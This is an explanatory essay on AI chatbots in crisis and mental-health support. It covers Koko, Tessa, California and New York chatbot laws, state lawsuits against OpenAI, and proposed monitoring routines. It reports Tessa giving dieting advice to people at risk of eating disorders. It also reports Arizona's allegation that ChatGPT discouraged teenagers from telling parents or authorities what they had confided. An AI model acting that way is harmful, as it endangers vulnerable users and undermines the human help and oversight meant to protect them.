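Koko, another peer-support service, did send AI-drafted messages to people seeking help. Its co-founder Rob Morris wrote in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received support written with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Recipients rated these messages higher than those people had written alone, and response times fell by half. Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty.

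In *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, Neville (2025) describes the public outcry over Koko and writes that the service had not obtained help-seekers' informed consent. Morris said the messages carried a note about the bot's involvement. But a note on a message that has already arrived gives the recipient little choice, so the objection about consent mostly stands.

Koko's ratings could be accurate and still miss whether people believe the responder is genuinely concerned about them. At Crisis Text Line, that belief had the closest link to a good result. An AI-written sentence could weaken it in every later message, including those the responder wrote alone. Neville also cites an Australian survey in which about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology. The survey came out in 2022, before ChatGPT, and people don't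 always do what they say they will. But if even a tenth of the people who said this stayed away, slightly warmer wording probably wouldn't make up for it.

Some volunteers have used AI without waiting for their service to decide. Neville interviewed Crisis Text Line volunteers who used ChatGPT to proofread, look up mental health topics or find ways to respond, bypassing the vetted resources that the service gives them. One pasted in excerpts of real conversations, which sent texters' words to a company they had not contacted.

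Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct* (2026) now prohibits using outside AI in connection with texter conversations "for any purpose". The ban covers drafting replies, entering texters' messages into an AI tool and asking an AI about the service's own protocols. The stated reasons are confidentiality, texters' trust and the promise of a human connection. The code does not rule out the service's own software, such as automated triage. Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line, goes further and states publicly that machine learning does not shape its support.

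The ban on outside chatbots seems right for now, because the service can't check what a chatbot suggested or what happens to the text afterward. It will be hard to enforce because supervisors see the messages a volunteer sends but not what else is on the volunteer's screen. Volunteers who turned to ChatGPT evidently wanted quick answers, so a faster search of the approved material might reduce chatbot use more than a warning would. If a service later wants AI drafting, it could build a tool that saves each draft beside the message sent, so that reviewers can see whether volunteers are editing the drafts or just approving them.

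### The chatbot that changed after its trial

Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, did well in a trial but later failed publicly. Researchers designed it as a prevention program, with replies that people had written in advance. In a randomized trial of about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used the chatbot became somewhat less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

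In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, was offering a chatbot called Tessa while it prepared to close its human helpline. That May an activist, Sharon Maxwell, reported that Tessa had given her dieting advice, such as telling her to cut calories. NEDA quickly took the chatbot down. Cass, the company that ran the software, had added a generative AI feature that answered questions. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

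The trial had tested scripted replies, so it was no longer good evidence about software that could compose its own. Dieting advice that might be unremarkable in a fitness app was dangerous for Tessa's users, and a general safety test could easily miss that danger. Maxwell, a member of the public who had lived with an eating disorder, recognized the advice as harmful and raised the alarm, but someone with an active eating disorder might have followed it.

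A charity that buys a chatbot should therefore have a contract that forbids changes to the model, its instructions or its features without notice and a new test. The charity should also keep its human service open. Because NEDA was closing its helpline, users who lost access to Tessa could not simply go back to the people it was meant to replace.

### Whether to pass people on or keep talking

Nearly everyone agrees that a general-purpose chatbot should offer a crisis line when it recognizes danger, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that search engines have offered one for more than a decade. The main dispute is over what the chatbot should do if the person sees the number and keeps typing. Some want it to pass the person on quickly and stop, while others think this abandons people who will not call anyone.

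One reason for a chatbot to pass suicidal people on to a crisis line is that the call may help them. Nearly all the suicidal Lifeline callers in the follow-up study said it had, but they had already decided to call, so their answers can't show what happens to someone who gets a number and doesn't use it. No comparable study has followed suicidal people who confided in a general-purpose chatbot. Ending the chat also avoids the failures seen in long conversations. Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes the chatbot's availability kept her daughter from confiding in people.

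There is good evidence that many people won't act on a referral. Over half of Shout's texters said they would not have sought help otherwise, and fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. Saltz and Leibowicz add that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. They argue that ending a conversation during a crisis may itself do harm, and they quote McBain and colleagues' description of such "hard stops" as possibly a missed opportunity. This evidence shows that a referral alone leaves many people without help, but not that talking to a chatbot helps them.

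Whether a chatbot should keep talking to suicidal users depends on how many more of them would contact a crisis line if it stopped, and on how much good or harm its conversations do. Nobody has measured either, but suppose that 10 of every 100 such users would contact a crisis line if the chatbot stopped, and only 5 if it kept talking. Stopping gains five contacts. Continuing gives 95 people a conversation with the chatbot, of whom five would otherwise have talked to a responder and 90 would have had no such conversation. Continuing is therefore better if a chatbot conversation does, on average, more than a nineteenth (5 ÷ 95) as much good as contact with a crisis line. If the conversations do harm on average, stopping is better even if nobody calls.

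Given that uncertainty, a narrow role is probably the most defensible one for a chatbot. It would immediately offer to connect the user to a person, ask about immediate danger, and stay in the conversation until someone arrives or the user is safer. It would not provide weeks of therapy. If a developer can't show that its chatbot stays safe for the length of such a conversation, the chatbot should hand the user over sooner, even though some users will close the app.

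### What California and New York require

Lawmakers have so far required referral but haven't settled whether the chatbot should keep talking. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, covers AI that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. The definition probably covers general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT, since many people use them for company. The table shows California's and New York's laws as of early December 2026.

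| Law | When it applies | Main duty on suicide and self-harm | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026; yearly reports from July 1, 2027 | Maintain and publish a crisis protocol; refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 5, 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts; refer users to a crisis service | Up to $15,000 a day |
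| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Main duties from July 1, 2027 | If a child is in imminent danger, alert a parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line | Up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation; harmed children can sue |
| New York's law on chatbots and minors | From January 1, 2027 | Do not offer minors features that encourage self-harm | Up to $25,000 |

New York's companion law also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user isn't communicating with a human. The attorney general enforces it, and WSHU (2025) reports that the fines will help fund suicide prevention programs. The governor signed the newer law on October 28, 2026. It is a separate article of the state's business law, so the companion law's duty to detect and refer remains. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse counts 12 categories of features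 that the newer law bans. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the state will also open a public website for complaints.

SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many times their chatbots referred someone to a crisis service during the previous calendar year. The first reports should cover 2026, so companies should already be counting. The number will be hard to interpret, because a company that reports 100,000 referrals may have found nearly everyone in danger, or it may have missed most of them and sent helpline numbers to people who were not in danger, such as those writing novels. Companies must also measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but according to Daily Journal, the law offers no guidance on which methods are suitable. The state would learn more if companies also reported how many cases their detectors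 missed in a random sample.

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets a company respond to a credible and imminent threat by either notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's or giving the child a way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent line. The company can't choose to notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child.

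After such an alert, or if the company knows "based on the child user's conversations" that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. Lawyers may disagree over whether the quoted phrase covers a death the company learns about from the family, so a careful company would preserve the records in that case too.

Other parts of the law could make a crisis harder to handle. By default, children are limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. The GovBuddy text contains no exception for a crisis. The average text conversation on 988 lasts 53 minutes, so a child who mentions suicide after half an hour of homework help could reach the limit before the conversation is finished. Companies should offer the connection to a person well before then. The law also requires reasonable measures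 to stop a chatbot from trying to treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. It's unclear whether helping a child write a safety plan counts as treatment.

Adam's Law also appears to leave a temporary gap in protections for minors. It deletes the ones in SB 243, including break reminders every three hours. The deletion has no date of its own, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027, but the main replacements don't start until July 1. Companies can avoid the gap by keeping the old reminders until the new rules begin.

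### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are also using older consumer protection laws. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The central accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. The alleged harms include promoting, assisting or failing to discourage suicide, giving dangerous medical advice, and encouraging delusions.

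Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from telling parents, authorities or friends what they had told the chatbot, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If the state can prove this, it would be among the most serious claims for crisis care, because the chatbot would have undermined the referrals it was supposed to make.

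OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", pointing to parental controls and break reminders. It added that no system can be perfect and that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The company has a fair point about timing, since Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate the August release of ChatGPT for Teens. The states answer that it's far from clear the current version is less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's October tests give them some support.

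The courts have yet to decide whether these allegations are true. Florida had already sued in June, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California followed in November, also accusing the company of deceptive safety claims. California's suit brings the number of states suing to ten.

The suits give companies reasons both to withhold and to publish their failure rates. Published rates could help a plaintiff show that a company knew about a danger. But the states are suing over safety claims that they say the company couldn't support, and a company that publishes its failure rates is less likely to mislead anyone about them.

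### The standards that Crisis Text Line is helping to write

A company that wants to publish such figures has no agreed standard to measure them against. On August 17, 2026, Crisis Text Line (2026) announced that it had joined the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, as a founding standards partner. The standards will cover self-harm, suicidality and emotional manipulation in AI products that young people use. The partners expected to publish the first ones in late 2026 or early 2027.

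Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* emphasizes that young people often express distress indirectly, over a whole conversation and in changing language. A crisis service's experience is most useful for these cases, because current models already handle obvious crises fairly well. The announcements describe Crisis Text Line as contributing expertise and don't mention handing over transcripts. Given the history with Loris, the partners should say plainly whether the tests will include any texters' messages.

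Good standards would specify both how a model should reply in a test and what the company must measure after release. They should also allow for evidence that referral isn't always the best response. A crisis service has a reason to favor referrals to crisis services, even if referral is the right response.

### A routine for checking a chatbot in use

An operator can start before the standards are ready by having trained people read a random sample of crisis conversations every week. They should look for serious failures, such as helping with a plan, missing a clear disclosure, discouraging the person from telling anyone, or falsely promising that help is coming. The sample should include conversations that the detector did not flag, and it should overrepresent conversations that are long, with children, or in less common languages.

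The sample has to be larger than people might expect. If reviewers find no serious failures in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be about 1%. (With no failures in n conversations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ n.) At 1.2 million conversations a week, that could mean 12,000 serious failures a week. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 conversations without a failure, or 250 hours of reading at five minutes each. A large AI company can easily do this much reading. A small charity could build up its sample over several months, as long as the software doesn't change during that time.

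The operator should publish the number of conversations sampled, the number of failures of each kind, and the software version. It should also report how long flagged conversations waited for a reviewer and how often reviewers disagreed.

**Investigating deaths.** A company may never learn that a user has died, because it sees only an inactive account. Families, clinicians and crisis services so need an easy way to report a death or serious injury. Adam's Law will require a public reporting channel for child safety incidents, and it would make sense for the same channel to cover users of all ages.

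The investigation should establish what the person wrote, what the chatbot replied, what the detector flagged and what any reviewer did. The company needs to save the model version, its instructions and any notes carried over from earlier conversations, because a later model may reply differently to the same words. Someone outside the product team should lead the work.

The investigator could reduce hindsight bias by mixing the transcript with nine others from people who seemed to be at similar risk, then asking clinicians to judge all ten without knowing which person died. If the clinicians find the same failure in several transcripts, the problem extends beyond this case. The company should give the family the findings and publish the lessons, getting the family's agreement first if publication could identify someone.

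**Retesting after each change.** Adam's Law will require a new risk assessment before a company releases a chatbot whose function or performance has materially changed. Tessa's failure is a reason to retest after smaller changes too. A new filter, a longer memory or rewritten instructions can change how a chatbot handles a crisis even if the underlying model stays the same.

Small test sets will miss changes that matter. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious failures from 2% to 3%, an operator needs about 3,800 conversations with each version of the AI. Simulated users make a test of that size practical. The operator can then release the new version to a small share of users, compare samples of real conversations from both versions, and keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

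Operators should set the conditions for withdrawing an AI system before launch, because a team that has just released a product will find reasons to delay. The conditions below are only a starting point.

| What the operator finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Serious failures exceed the published limit | Return to the previous version |
| Reviewers fall far behind | Tell users that human review is delayed, and show faster ways to get help |
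| The connection to a crisis line fails | Show the number, say that the connection isn't working, and alert the crisis line |
| A death review finds a failure that the operator can't yet fix | Stop open-ended crisis conversations and use a short reply written by clinicians, with a connection to a person |

A general-purpose chatbot can't withdraw from crises altogether, because people will keep bringing them up. The short reply in the last row is a hard stop, with the drawbacks that critics describe, so the operator should treat it as temporary. The operator should also authorize someone who isn't responsible for the product's growth to switch to the short reply at night or on a weekend.
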